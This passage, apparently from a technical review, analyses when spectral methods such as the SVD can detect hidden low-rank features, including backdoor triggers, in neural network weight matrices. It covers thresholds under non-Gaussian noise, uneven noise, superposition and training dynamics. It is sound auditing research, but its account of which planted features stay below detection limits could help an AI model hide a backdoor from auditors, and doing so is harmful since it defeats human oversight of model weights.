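Combining several matrices helps more. If K matrices of the same shape write the same direction u, an auditor can place them side by side and run one SVD on the result. The joint spike is √K times as strong, and the threshold for each separate spike falls to (c/K)^(1/4). For ten square matrices this threshold is 0.56, so a joint SVD would narrowly miss spikes of strength 0.5. With twenty matrices, it would find them. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Multi-View Spiked Wigner Models* (2026) analyses a spectral method for multiple noisy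 views of a signal and shows that, for several natural kinds of spike, no estimator works below that method's threshold.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

The SVD does not use the shape of the noise distribution, so its threshold is the same for all independent noise entries of a given variance, provided that extreme values are rare enough. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, showed that when the noise distribution is smooth but not Gaussian, an auditor can detect weaker features by applying a suitable function to every entry before running the SVD. Their result is for symmetric matrices, where the spectral threshold is also 1.

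If the matrix is scaled so that the noise entries have variance 1 and density p, the best function to apply to each entry is f(x) = −p′(x)/p(x). A spike that shifts an entry from x to x + ε changes the transformed entry from f(x) to about f(x) + εf′(x). The average of f′(x) over the noise and the variance of f(x) both equal the Fisher information F, the integral of p′(x)²/p(x). The transformation therefore multiplies the spike by F but the noise's standard deviation by only √F, which lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/√F. F is 1 for Gaussian noise and greater than 1 for any other smooth density with the same variance, so the threshold is highest for Gaussian noise. For spikes with random directions, Perry and colleagues also proved that no test is reliable below 1/√F.

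*Weak detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) gives an example in which the noise has density 1/(2cosh(πx/2)), with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. For this density, f(x) is (π/2)tanh(πx/2), which scales small entries almost linearly and caps large ones. F is π²/8, so the threshold on θ falls to 0.90. The gain can be larger when the noise has two peaks. Perry and colleagues show an example with noise concentrated near +1 and −1, where a 1,200 by 1,200 matrix with a spike of strength 0.9 has no outlier eigenvalue before the transformation and a clear one after it. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) proves that transforming the entries also lowers the threshold for rectangular matrices.

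If the noise entries were exactly +1 or −1, the auditor could subtract them and recover the spike at any strength. This doesn't work on a model whose weights have been rounded to a few values, because rounding acts on the sum of noise and spike and removes the small offsets the spike adds.

Applying the wrong function to a matrix's entries can hide a spike. In *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023) studied functions whose average output does not change to first order when the noise is shifted slightly. The absolute value is one of these when the noise is symmetric around zero, because a small positive shift makes positive entries larger and negative entries smaller in size, and the two effects cancel on average. The spike must then grow in proportion to n^(1/4) to stay visible. For a symmetric matrix with n = 4096 and Gaussian entries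 in both the noise and the hidden direction, the threshold is about 5.7 by their formula. An auditor who takes the absolute values of the weights before running an SVD would therefore miss features that a plain SVD could find.

### Features with a known form

An auditor may know what kind of direction to expect without knowing the direction itself. For example, if a feature involves only a few neurons, one of its directions is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. A test that uses only singular values can't exploit this sparsity. Perry and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, such a test is unreliable below the threshold whatever form the direction has.

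Even tests that use the entries can't always detect a spike below the spectral threshold. Suppose every entry of the hidden direction is either +1/√n or −1/√n. The threshold stays the same, even though only 2ⁿ directions are possible. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of n random signs divided by n, which is nearly Gaussian, so the second moment has the same limit as before. Perry and colleagues report only one exception for two-valued directions, which occurs when the data have less variance along the hidden direction than elsewhere. That exception doesn't apply to a spike in a weight matrix, because the spike adds variance.

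Knowing the form does help to estimate a direction once the spike is above the threshold. The standard algorithm for this is approximate message passing. In the version by Montanari and Venkataramanan (2019), in *Estimation of Low-Rank Matrices via Approximate Message Passing*, it starts from the top eigenvector of a symmetric matrix A and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = A f(xₜ) − bₜ f(xₜ₋₁).

The function f acts on each entry and moves the estimate towards the expected form. For a sparse direction, f can set small entries to zero, and for a two-valued direction it is an S-shaped curve. Multiplying by A brings in the data again. In the last term, bₜ is the average slope of f at the current entries. This term corrects for the estimate's existing dependence on the noise in A, which would otherwise feed errors from earlier steps into later ones.

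For a two-valued direction at θ = 1.5, the top eigenvector has an overlap of 0.56 with the true direction, and the message-passing equations give an overlap of about 0.69. For a direction without structure, the top eigenvector is the best estimate. Message passing usually has the same threshold as the SVD, so it mainly improves the estimate of a feature that the SVD has detected.

Sparse directions can lower the threshold itself. In the symmetric Gaussian model, both detection and recovery below θ = 1 become possible in principle when fewer than about 9% of the direction's entries are non-zero, or about 370 out of 4096. Perry and colleagues review proofs of both results and report a proof that detection below θ = 1 is impossible when more than about 13.8% are non-zero. Whether detection is possible between 9% and 13.8% is unsettled. The methods that succeed below the threshold at these densities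 essentially search through an enormous number of possible directions. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can replace them when the fraction of non-zero entries stays fixed as the matrix grows.

Much sparser features are easier to detect because sorting the entries by size can expose them. Sorting works even for a spike spread evenly over ten rows and ten columns of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, because at θ = 1 the spike changes each affected entry by 6.4 standard deviations. *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model* (2026) studies similar thresholding methods for cases where the noise is also sparse.

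### Noise with dependent entries

Most of these results assume that the noise entries are independent. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise* (Chen, Skerk and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that the noise has uniformly random singular vectors. Its singular values can follow almost any distribution, so its entries can depend on one another. The paper derives equations for the smallest possible error in estimating a spike of known form. It uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them.

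The same equations describe the end point of orthogonal approximate message passing, a version of the algorithm that adapts to the singular values of the noise. If the equations have one informative solution, the algorithm should reach the smallest possible error. When there are several solutions, it can stop at a worse estimate than the data allow. The best achievable result therefore depends on θ, the spectrum of the noise and the form of the spike.

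Chen, Liu and Ma (2025) point out in *Orthogonal Approximate Message Passing with Optimal Spectral Initializations* that when noise is dependent, a single spike can produce several outliers in the SVD, each containing part of the information about the spike's direction. The top singular vector may not be the most informative, and an auditor who counts outliers could report several features where there is only one. The paper's method combines the outliers into one estimate, which requires working out the relative signs of the singular vectors.

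### What is possible but not feasible

Suppose a feature raises every entry in a block of L rows and L columns by one standard deviation of the noise. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is a spike of strength L/64, so the SVD can detect it only if the block is larger than 64 by 64.

An auditor who knew that the feature had this form could instead sum the entries of every possible block. The sum over the true block is L standard deviations above its noise-only average. The largest of N pure-noise sums is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. For L = 30 there are about 10¹⁵² blocks, so the largest noise sum would be about 26 standard deviations above average, and the true block would stand out at 30. This search would detect a spike of strength 0.47, but no computer could complete it.

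Montanari and colleagues study a symmetric version of this example and relate it to the planted clique problem. In a random graph of n points, each pair is joined with probability one half. The task is to tell such a graph from one in which every pair among k chosen points has also been joined, forming a clique. This is possible in principle once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, the size of the largest clique that occurs by chance, but all known polynomial-time algorithms require k to be at least some constant times √n. Message passing lowers that constant to about 0.61.

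The same difficulty appears in sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a high-variance direction with at most k non-zero entries. For N samples of d variables, exhaustive search needs a covariance spike θ² of about √(k ln d/N), while the standard fast method needs about √(k² ln d/N), ignoring constant factors. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, gave a reason for the gap by turning a graph into a data set in which a planted clique becomes a sparse direction. A fast algorithm that reliably detected much weaker sparse directions would therefore also detect cliques that no known fast algorithm can find. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, extended this approach from detecting the direction to estimating it. They assumed only that finding the whole clique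 is hard, which is weaker than assuming that detecting it is hard.

These results assume that the planted clique problem is hard, which nobody has proved. The original construction produces data whose entries are all +1 or −1, and *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) notes that it therefore doesn't establish hardness for Gaussian data with a sparse spike. The hardness also concerns how running time grows with matrix size, so it doesn't determine which features are out of reach in a particular 4096 by 4096 matrix. Still, Shafi Goldwasser and other theorists have used hardness of this kind to show that some deliberately hidden behaviours cannot be found efficiently from the weights.

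### What a known direction buys

Prior knowledge helps most when it supplies the directions themselves. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger phrase and output can get a candidate for v by running the model on the phrase and a candidate for u from the output.

If both candidates are correct, the auditor needs only one number,

uᵀWv = θ + uᵀXv.

The noise term uᵀXv has a standard deviation of 1/√m, or 1/64 (about 0.016) for the 4096 by 4096 matrix. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, the test detects a spike of strength 0.05 half the time and raises a false alarm on about one in 700 clean matrices. The blind SVD needs a spike twenty times as strong, at θ = 1.

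Testing many candidates raises the cut-off only slowly. With a million pairs (u, v), the largest noise value is about √(2 ln 10⁶) ≈ 5.3 standard deviations, so the cut-off rises to 0.08. With a trillion pairs, it is about 0.12.

Suppose the auditor knows v but not u. The vector Wv equals θu + Xv. Without a spike, its squared length averages n/m, which is 1 here, with a standard deviation of √(2n)/m ≈ 0.022. The spike adds about θ², which exceeds three standard deviations when θ is 0.26. To check the noise level, the auditor can compare the length of Wv with the lengths for random input directions. Wv also estimates u, with an overlap of θ²/(θ² + c). At θ = 0.26 the overlap is 0.06, about 250 times the overlap expected by chance, and there is no threshold below which it drops to zero.

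| Prior knowledge | Quantity tested | Strength needed, normalised | Strength needed if s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Largest singular value | 1 | 1.28 |
| v is one of a million candidates | Length of Wv | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| v | Length of Wv | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| (u, v) is one of a million pairs | uᵀWv | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| u and v | uᵀWv | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With s = 0.02, spikes of strength 0.1 to 1.28 can affect the layer's output without producing an outlier. The test with both directions known can detect spikes throughout that range, and the test with a million pairs can detect them in nearly all of it.

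These figures assume that the correct directions are among the candidates. If the candidates for u and v have cosines a and b with the true directions, the test measures abθ instead of θ. With cosines of 0.5, the limit for a million pairs rises from 0.08 to 0.33. With cosines of 0.25, it rises to 1.3, which is above the threshold for the blind SVD. Random guessing can't supply good candidates, since the chance that a random direction in 4096 dimensions has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one is below 10⁻²⁵⁰.

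The detection limit for the same matrix can therefore be 1 or 0.05, depending on the test and the candidates known in advance. An auditor who reports a limit has to state both.

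## Many features at once and uneven noise

The thresholds so far apply to one hidden feature in noise whose entries all have the same variance. A trained matrix probably contains many features, and its noise may have higher variance in some rows than in others. Either difference can move the threshold, and in some cases no single threshold applies.

### A few features, or a slowly growing number

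If the number of spikes stays fixed while the matrix grows, and their directions are orthogonal, each spike follows the one-spike formulas. In matrices of realistic size, these formulas become inaccurate even with few spikes. Landau, Mel and Ganguli (2023), in *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices and optimal estimation*, simulated matrices with 1,000 rows and several equal spikes. With as few as 10 spikes, the largest singular value and its overlap differed substantially from the formulas' predictions.

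This happens because the noise mixes the spikes with each other. The noise restricted to the directions of K spikes is a K by K block of random entries with variance 1/m. If the spikes are strong and equal, this block spreads their outliers up to about √(2K/m) on either side of the expected position. For 10 spikes and m = 1,000, that is 0.14. An auditor who estimates the spikes' strength from the largest outlier will therefore get too high a value.

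Shmalo lets the number of spikes r grow with the matrix, but more slowly than its dimension n, and proves that the threshold is still c^(1/4). Adding r spikes changes the share of singular values below any given level by at most 2r/n, so the bulk keeps its shape. Locating the outliers is harder. For one spike in a symmetric matrix, the outlier's position depended on the single number uᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹u, which is close to an average over the eigenvalues of the noise. For r spikes in a rectangular matrix, the positions depend on a 2r by 2r table of such numbers, one for each pair of hidden directions.

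Shmalo's main assumption, the subspace local law, is that this table as a whole is close to what noise without preferred directions would give: φ(z) on the diagonal for the output directions, ψ(z) on the diagonal for the input directions, and zero everywhere else. The table must be close as a whole, not just entry by entry, because many small errors can add up along one combination of directions and misplace an outlier. Errors of about 1/√n per entry can add up to about √(r/n), which vanishes in the limit only if r is small compared with n. For 40 features in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, √(r/n) is about 0.1, so the limiting formulas may be off by roughly that much.

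Shmalo verifies the assumption only for signals that are independent of the noise, though learned features may depend on it. Given that independence, the assumption holds for Gaussian noise and any such r. For noise with other independent entries, his proof requires large deviations to be extremely rare. Under a weaker and more standard guarantee, the proof covers only a number of spikes proportional to ln n, which is about 8 for n = 4096.

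When two spikes have equal strength, an SVD cannot identify them individually, even without noise. If P = θ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ), rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves P unchanged, so an SVD could return any of the rotated pairs. With noise, the same problem arises when two strengths differ by less than the error in the outliers' positions, so Shmalo states his results for the subspace that the recovered vectors span. For two features of strength 1.5 in a square matrix, each recovered vector has an overlap of 0.56 with the plane of the true directions. If that overlap divides evenly between the features, the vector's overlap with each is only 0.28. The auditor finds the correct number of outliers and a good estimate of the plane, but cannot tell which directions in the plane are the features.

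### When features fill a share of the dimensions

The number of features could also be proportional to the dimension, r = bn for a fixed share b. Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko (2026), in *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices*, report simulations of a three-layer network in which the number of spikes grew with matrix size. They analyse symmetric matrices in which some outliers lie above a background signal that can have full rank. With noise of variance 1/n, a spike of strength θ above the background produces an outlier if the average of 1/(θ − t)² over all background strengths t is less than 1. Without a background, every t is zero and the condition reduces to θ > 1.

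The same condition applies to a square weight matrix if each background strength counts half as t and half as −t. For bn background features of strength t it becomes

(1 − b)/θ² + (b/2)·[1/(θ − t)² + 1/(θ + t)²] < 1.

Suppose a 4096 by 4096 matrix contains 410 features of strength 0.8, so b is 0.1. Each feature would be undetectable on its own, but together they raise the threshold for any stronger feature from 1 to 1.18.

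Landau and colleagues studied features of equal strength, with b = 0.25, noise variance 1/m and an aspect ratio of 0.7. The one-spike threshold in this setting is 0.915. At strength 0.8, the singular values form a single hump that extends beyond the edge of the noise. At 1.5 the hump has two peaks, and at 2 the features form a separate band. In the fixed-rank theory, there is no two-peaked stage and the features separate at a much lower strength.

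Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, derived the strength at which a separate band appears. For small b it is given by

θ² ≈ √c · [1 + (3/2)(1 + √c)^(2/3) b^(1/3)].

Because of the cube root, the required strength rises steeply as soon as b is above zero. For 41 equal features in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, or b = 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of 1.23. An exact solution for square matrices gives 1.26 for 41 features and 1.55 for 410. For 41 features in a 4096 by 14336 matrix, the formula predicts that the threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.87. Forner and colleagues obtained these results with the replica method, and their simulations agree with the predicted spectra.

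Real features would not all have the same strength. When Forner and colleagues made the squared strengths follow an inverse-square power law, the upper part of the spectrum followed the same law. An auditor looking for a gap between noise and features would not find one in such a matrix.

With many features, recovery also doesn't require a gap in the spectrum. Landau and colleagues found that the leading singular vectors overlap with the features' subspace even when there is no gap, and that this overlap increases smoothly with feature strength. For the 410 features of strength 0.8, the singular vectors at the upper edge have about 36% of their squared length in that subspace, compared with 10% by chance. The features move the edge from 2 to 2.10, so an auditor who knows the noise variance could detect that the matrix contains signal. An auditor who estimates the variance from the whole matrix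 would expect an edge of 2.06, because the features add 6.4% to the variance. The actual edge still exceeds that estimate by more than ten times its random variation.

This is only partial recovery of a 410-dimensional subspace. An overlap of 36% spread over 410 features averages less than 0.1% per feature, which is far too little to identify a backdoor's trigger.

The subspace is more useful for estimating the signal as a whole. The best method that keeps the observed singular vectors shrinks each singular value by an amount that depends on the entire spectrum. For Gaussian noise, a singular value z becomes

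z − 2c·h(z) − (1 − c)/z,

where h(z) is the average of z/(z² − σ²) over the observed singular values σ, with the infinities on either side of z cancelling. For pure noise the result is zero throughout the bulk. In simulations by Landau and colleagues with 1,000 by 500 matrices, this method beat shrinkage based on the fixed-rank theory whenever there were more than five spikes. Pourkamali and Macris (2024), in *Rectangular Rotational Invariant Estimator for High-Rank Matrix Estimation*, proved a justification for the Gaussian formula when the signal has no preferred directions. They expect the smallest possible error to change continuously with the strength of the signal, which would mean that the error has no sudden jump at any strength.

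If the noise is not Gaussian, an auditor can improve on shrinkage by using the individual entries. In *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) alternate between shrinking the singular values and correcting each entry according to the known noise distribution. They tested this on sparse noise, which is exactly zero in most entries. By their analysis, if an n × n matrix has a signal of rank γn and a share ρ of non-zero noise entries, the algorithm cannot recover the signal exactly when 2γ − γ² + ρ exceeds 1. Below that limit, recovery can depend on how strong the noise is relative to the signal. Stronger noise can help, probably because large isolated errors are easier to identify than small ones.

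The analysis relies on an unproved conjecture, although simulations with a rank-600 signal in a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix closely followed its predictions. Exact recovery also requires many noise entries to be zero or to take a few fixed values. Ordinary weights are unlikely to meet that condition, so an auditor should not expect exact recovery.

### Features that merge

The features so far have had orthogonal directions, but those in a network need not. For example, two features of strength 1.2 in a square matrix might have orthogonal output directions u₁ and u₂ but input directions v₁ and v₂ that are 60 degrees apart. Either feature alone would exceed the threshold of 1 and produce an outlier at 2.03.

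Their sum is P = 1.2(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). In the basis u₁, u₂, the matrix PPᵀ has rows (1.44, 0.72) and (0.72, 1.44), because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Its eigenvalues are 2.16 and 0.72, so the singular values of P are 1.47 and 0.85. W has one outlier singular value, at 2.15, and the component of strength 0.85 does not separate from the bulk.

The visible component reads the blend v₁ + v₂ and writes the blend u₁ + u₂. Its output direction overlaps each feature's output by 0.27, and its input direction overlaps each feature's input by 0.40. To work out which input produces which output, the auditor would need the differences v₁ − v₂ and u₁ − u₂, which are in the lost component. An auditor who counted outliers would report one feature with a blended trigger and a blended effect.

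More generally, if two features of strength θ have orthogonal outputs and the angle between their inputs has cosine a, they combine into components of strength θ√(1 + a) and θ√(1 − a). For two features of strength 1.2, the weaker component falls below the threshold when the angle between the inputs is less than about 72 degrees. Combining can also make weak features detectable. A feature of strength 0.9 is undetectable on its own, but two of them with inputs 60 degrees apart produce a component of strength 1.10.

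Removing the noise completely would make the component of strength 0.85 visible, but the SVD would still return blends of features, as in the earlier 2 by 2 example. To separate the features, the auditor would need activations or an assumption about the features, for example that their directions are sparse. The auditor may therefore be unable to identify a feature even when its strength is above a detection limit that accounts only for noise.

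### More features than dimensions

An n-dimensional space can hold only n orthogonal directions, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. A network can use these to represent more than n features, with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition. An n × m matrix with n ≤ m has at most n singular directions on each side, so if it contains K > n features, at least K − n of them can't have their own direction in the SVD. The others may merge as well, like the two features above.

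Suppose that an n by n matrix contains K features of strength t with random directions. Each feature adds t²/n² to the variance of an entry, so all K add Kt²/n², while the noise adds 1/n. In an SVD search for one feature, the others effectively act as extra noise and raise the spectral threshold to roughly √(1 + Kt²/n). With 8,192 features of strength 1 in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the threshold is about 1.73.

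If all the features have the same strength t, a feature can exceed the threshold only if t² > 1 + Kt²/n. When K is at least n, no t satisfies this condition, because strengthening the features also strengthens their interference. The SVD can then isolate only features that are considerably stronger than the typical one.

A test with known directions loses much less sensitivity. In the same example, the standard deviation of uᵀWv rises from 0.016 to 0.027, so a cut-off at three standard deviations rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

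### How the edge of the noise sets the threshold

The value c^(1/4) comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law. For noise with another distribution of singular values, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the threshold for a single spike unrelated to the noise as

1/√(φ(z₊)ψ(z₊)),

where z₊ is the bulk edge of that noise and φ and ψ are the averages defined earlier. Two kinds of noise with the same variance can have different thresholds, because singular values close to the edge contribute most to these averages.

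If the density of the noise eigenvalues does not fall to zero at the edge, the averages are infinite there and the threshold is zero. Take symmetric noise with variance 1 whose eigenvalues are spread evenly between −√3 and √3. A spike of any strength θ then produces an outlier at √3·coth(√3/θ), where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. However, a spike with θ = 0.3 is undetectable in practice in a matrix with n = 4096, because its outlier is only 0.00003 above the edge, while neighbouring eigenvalues are about 0.0008 apart.

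An auditor who assumed standard noise of the same variance would put the edge at 2 instead of 1.73. With that cut-off, the search would miss every spike weaker than 1.32 and raise no false alarms to suggest a mistake.

The opposite error occurs when the density falls to zero very gradually at the edge. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026) showed in *Discontinuous BBP transitions* that the overlap then jumps at the threshold instead of growing from zero. In the symmetric case, the overlap is 1/(θ²|g′(z)|), where g′(z) is the slope of g at the outlier. For standard noise, this slope is infinite at the edge, so the overlap starts at zero. If the density vanishes faster than linearly with distance from the edge, the slope there is finite and the overlap starts at a positive value.

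For example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and an eigenvalue density proportional to (7 − t²)² between −√7 and √7. The edge is then at 2.65 and the threshold is 2.12, about twice the value for standard noise. At the threshold, a spike's overlap jumps from zero to 0.625. An auditor who assumed an edge of 2 would mistake about 60 of the 4,096 noise eigenvalues for features. The auditor would also expect to find spikes between 1 and 2.12, which produce no outlier in the large-matrix limit.

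Finite size matters more here than for standard noise. Bocchi and colleagues found that informative eigenvectors can appear well below the limiting threshold, with large differences from one random matrix to the next. The density is so low near the edge that a finite matrix may have no eigenvalues there. If 4,096 eigenvalues were drawn independently from the density in the example, the largest would typically lie about 6% below the edge, and a spike of strength 1.9 could already overtake it. Whether a search succeeds would then depend partly on chance, so a single test with a planted feature would be a poor guide to the detection limit.

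Unequal noise levels can produce this kind of edge. Bocchi and colleagues analysed, among other cases, a covariance matrix built from samples with different weights, which corresponds to noise that is stronger in some columns of a weight matrix than in others. For the family of sample-weight distributions they used, a covariance matrix with as many samples as variables has such an edge if the density of the sample weights falls to zero at the maximum weight faster than the square of the distance from that maximum.

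### Unequal noise levels

When the noise variance is uneven, the threshold can also depend on where in the matrix a feature is. If half the rows of an m by m matrix have noise variance 1.5/m and the other half have 0.5/m, the average is still 1/m, but the bulk edge moves from 2 to 2.16. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, an auditor who assumed Marchenko–Pastur noise with the average variance would count about 80 noise singular values as outliers.

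The outlier condition for a spike now uses an average that depends on which rows u occupies, so the threshold also depends on those rows. The table assumes that the input direction v is spread evenly over the columns.

| Rows the feature writes to | Threshold, plain SVD | Threshold after dividing each row by its relative noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy half | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Quiet half | 1.44 | 0.71 |
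| All rows equally | 1.19 | 0.87 |

The plain SVD is worst at finding features in the low-noise rows, where they should be easiest to find. The noisy rows set the bulk edge that every feature must exceed. A feature that writes to the noisy rows can exceed it at a lower strength, because the leading singular vector can combine the feature with nearby noise directions that are almost as strong. This effect is weaker in the low-noise rows, so features there must be stronger to be detected. Rescaling the rows corrects this, but the auditor has to know or estimate their noise levels.

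Shmalo notes that when the noise affects the signal's directions unequally in this way, there is generally no single formula linking strength to outlier position. The position then depends on a matrix equation that contains the unknown directions. An auditor therefore can't convert a measured outlier's position into a strength or an overlap, even if the outlier is far from the bulk.

*Spike Estimation from Heteroscedastic Noise via Random Splitting* (Bao, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the strength without knowing the variances. For each entry of W, the auditor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put it in matrix A or B, leaving a zero in the other. The auditor then computes the eigenvalues of a larger matrix with A in the upper right block, the transpose of B in the lower left, and zeros elsewhere.

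An ordinary SVD is equivalent to using W in both blocks. Each noise entry then appears in both and is effectively squared, which pushes the outlier above the true strength by an amount that depends on the variances. After the split, no noise entry appears in both blocks, so this bias disappears. Each block keeps about half the signal, so a strong enough spike produces a real eigenvalue near θ/2, and doubling it gives an estimate of the strength θ.

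The eigenvalues of the noise fill a disc in the complex plane with radius √(‖T‖/2), where T is the table of entry variances and ‖T‖ is its largest singular value. A spike is visible if θ/2 exceeds this radius. For the symmetric version, Bao and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from eigenvalues well away from the real axis, where no spike should appear. The auditor can then set a cut-off even if the noise does not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

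The method raises the detection threshold. For noise of equal variance, the threshold is √2·c^(1/4), so for the 4096 by 4096 matrix with s = 0.02 it rises from 1.28 to 1.81. In the example with noisy and quiet rows, it is 1.50 in normalised units for every sufficiently spread-out direction, compared with 1.04 to 1.44 for the plain SVD. The auditor gets a known threshold and an unbiased estimate of strength, but can miss features that an SVD would find. The theory also assumes a fixed number of spikes, and it doesn't cover features concentrated on a few entries because the coin tosses would divide them too unevenly.

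### Noise with outliers of its own

If the noise entries depend on each other or share a non-zero mean, the noise alone can produce outliers. For example, the noise entries in the 4096 by 4096 matrix with s = 0.02 might average 0.0005 instead of zero. This offset is only a fortieth of the standard deviation, but it adds a spike of strength 0.0005 × 4096 ≈ 2.05 along the direction whose coordinates are all equal. The largest singular value rises from 2.56 to 2.85, and an auditor who assumed Marchenko–Pastur noise would mistake this outlier for a feature.

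A real feature of strength 1.8, orthogonal to this offset, would produce the second-largest singular value, at 2.71, so the top singular vector would have almost no overlap with the feature. If the feature's strength rose past 2.05, its singular value would become the largest, and the top singular vector's overlap with the feature would jump to about 0.61.

*Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) analyses the same kind of jump in noise matrices whose entries depend on the positions of random points. There too, the overlap between the top eigenvector and the signal stays at zero until the signal's eigenvalue overtakes the outlier that the noise produces. An auditor can remove a known offset by subtracting the mean of the entries, but this doesn't remove outliers from other kinds of dependence. A search that stops at the top singular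 vector would return one of these noise outliers and miss a feature strong enough to have its own outlier.

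## Models of training that predict when a feature becomes visible

The spikes so far had fixed strengths, but in a real network a feature starts with no strength and grows during training, while the noise around it may change too. Recent work uses models of training simple enough to solve to predict when a growing feature first produces an outlier. This work starts from the property that if the correct answer depends on only a few directions of the input, the first gradient updates to a two-layer network have low rank. The updated weight matrix is then close to noise plus a few spikes. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) takes this low-rank property from earlier research.

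### A feature that grows while the noise shrinks

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a case with a single linear layer. A fixed "teacher" matrix uvᵀ, of strength 1, gives the correct output for every input. A "student" matrix W is trained to match it, starting from random entries of variance κ²/m, where κ sets the scale of the initial noise. The inputs are random, with no preferred direction, and unlimited in number.

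For squared error, the average gradient is W − uvᵀ. One step of gradient descent with step size ε (the learning rate) therefore gives

W′ = (1 − ε)W + εuvᵀ,

so each step shrinks the noise by a factor of 1 − ε and adds some of the teacher. After t steps,

Wₜ = (1 − ε)ᵗW₀ + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]uvᵀ.

The noise now has scale κ(1 − ε)ᵗ and the feature has strength 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. An outlier appears once the strength exceeds c^(1/4) times the noise scale, which happens when

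t > ln(1 + c^(1/4)κ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

This time is finite for any ε between 0 and 1, so the feature eventually becomes visible. Setting t = 1 gives the critical step size, c^(1/4)κ/(1 + c^(1/4)κ), above which one step is enough.

Park and colleagues write the threshold as θ² = σ²(√r + r), where r is the aspect ratio c and σ is the current noise scale. It looks different from the usual threshold because their θ includes some noise. They collect everything that multiplies vᵀ into one vector, which includes the noise's output for the input v, with squared length rσ². Subtracting rσ² leaves (learned strength)² = √r·σ², so the learned strength at the threshold is r^(1/4)σ, which matches the usual result. An auditor who mistook their θ for the strength of the feature would set the threshold for a square matrix 41% too high.

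For the 4096 by 4096 matrix with initial noise of standard deviation 0.02 per entry (so κ is 1.28) and a step size of 0.01, the outlier appears just after step 82.

| Step | Noise scale | Feature strength | Bulk edge | Largest singular value | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 82 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
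| 150 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

A feature of strength 1 is below the initial noise's detection threshold of 1.28, so it becomes visible only because the noise shrinks. The largest singular value is still falling when this happens, so a plot of that value alone during training would show no sign of the transition.

Doubling the step size to 0.02 halves the waiting time to about 41 steps. Doubling the initial noise delays the outlier from step 82 to step 126, a weaker effect because the waiting time depends on κ through a logarithm.

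An auditor who also has the starting weights W₀ can do much better by subtracting the multiple of W₀ that best fits Wₜ, which leaves almost nothing except the feature. In this model, subtracting W₀ itself leaves [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ](uvᵀ − W₀). The feature and the noise grow at the same rate in this difference, so with κ = 1.28 the feature never becomes visible in it. Subtracting a fitted multiple of the original weights could also matter for a fine-tuned model if weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights during training) has left a scaled copy of them in ΔW.

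### Step size, initial noise and the four regimes

Park and colleagues sort combinations of step size and initial noise into four regimes, whose names come from the physics of magnets. The table describes the linear model.

| Regime | Step size | Outlier after one step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered, small steps | Below the critical step size | No | Outlier emerges once the noise has shrunk enough |
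| Ferromagnetic | Between the critical step size and 1 | Yes, aligned with the feature | Overlap rises towards 1 |
| Paramagnetic | Above 1 | Often | Training overshoots, and diverges above 2 |
| Disordered, large steps | Above 1, with large initial noise | No | Depends on whether the step size exceeds 2 |

The paper describes the noise as growing in the last regime, but its formula gives growth only for step sizes above 2. Between 1 and 2, the noise changes sign at every step but still shrinks, so an outlier eventually appears there too. The regimes therefore describe the first step most reliably.

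The feature is harder to see when the layer uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. One step then multiplies the noise by 1 − ε/2 and adds only ε/4 times the teacher. For κ = 1.28 and a square matrix, the critical step size rises from 0.56 for a linear layer to 1.44. Limited data also make the feature harder to see. With one training sample per input dimension, Park and colleagues found an outlier only in a narrow range of step sizes, and it disappeared at larger ones.

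For a test on real data, Park and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units to predict people's ages from about 20,000 photographs of faces, using many combinations of step size and initial noise. The network predicted well only in a central region of the diagram. No teacher is known for such a task, so they trained the network from several random starting points and compared the leading singular directions of the first layer across runs. A whole range of these directions agreed far more than expected by chance in the central region, but only at chance level in the disordered region.

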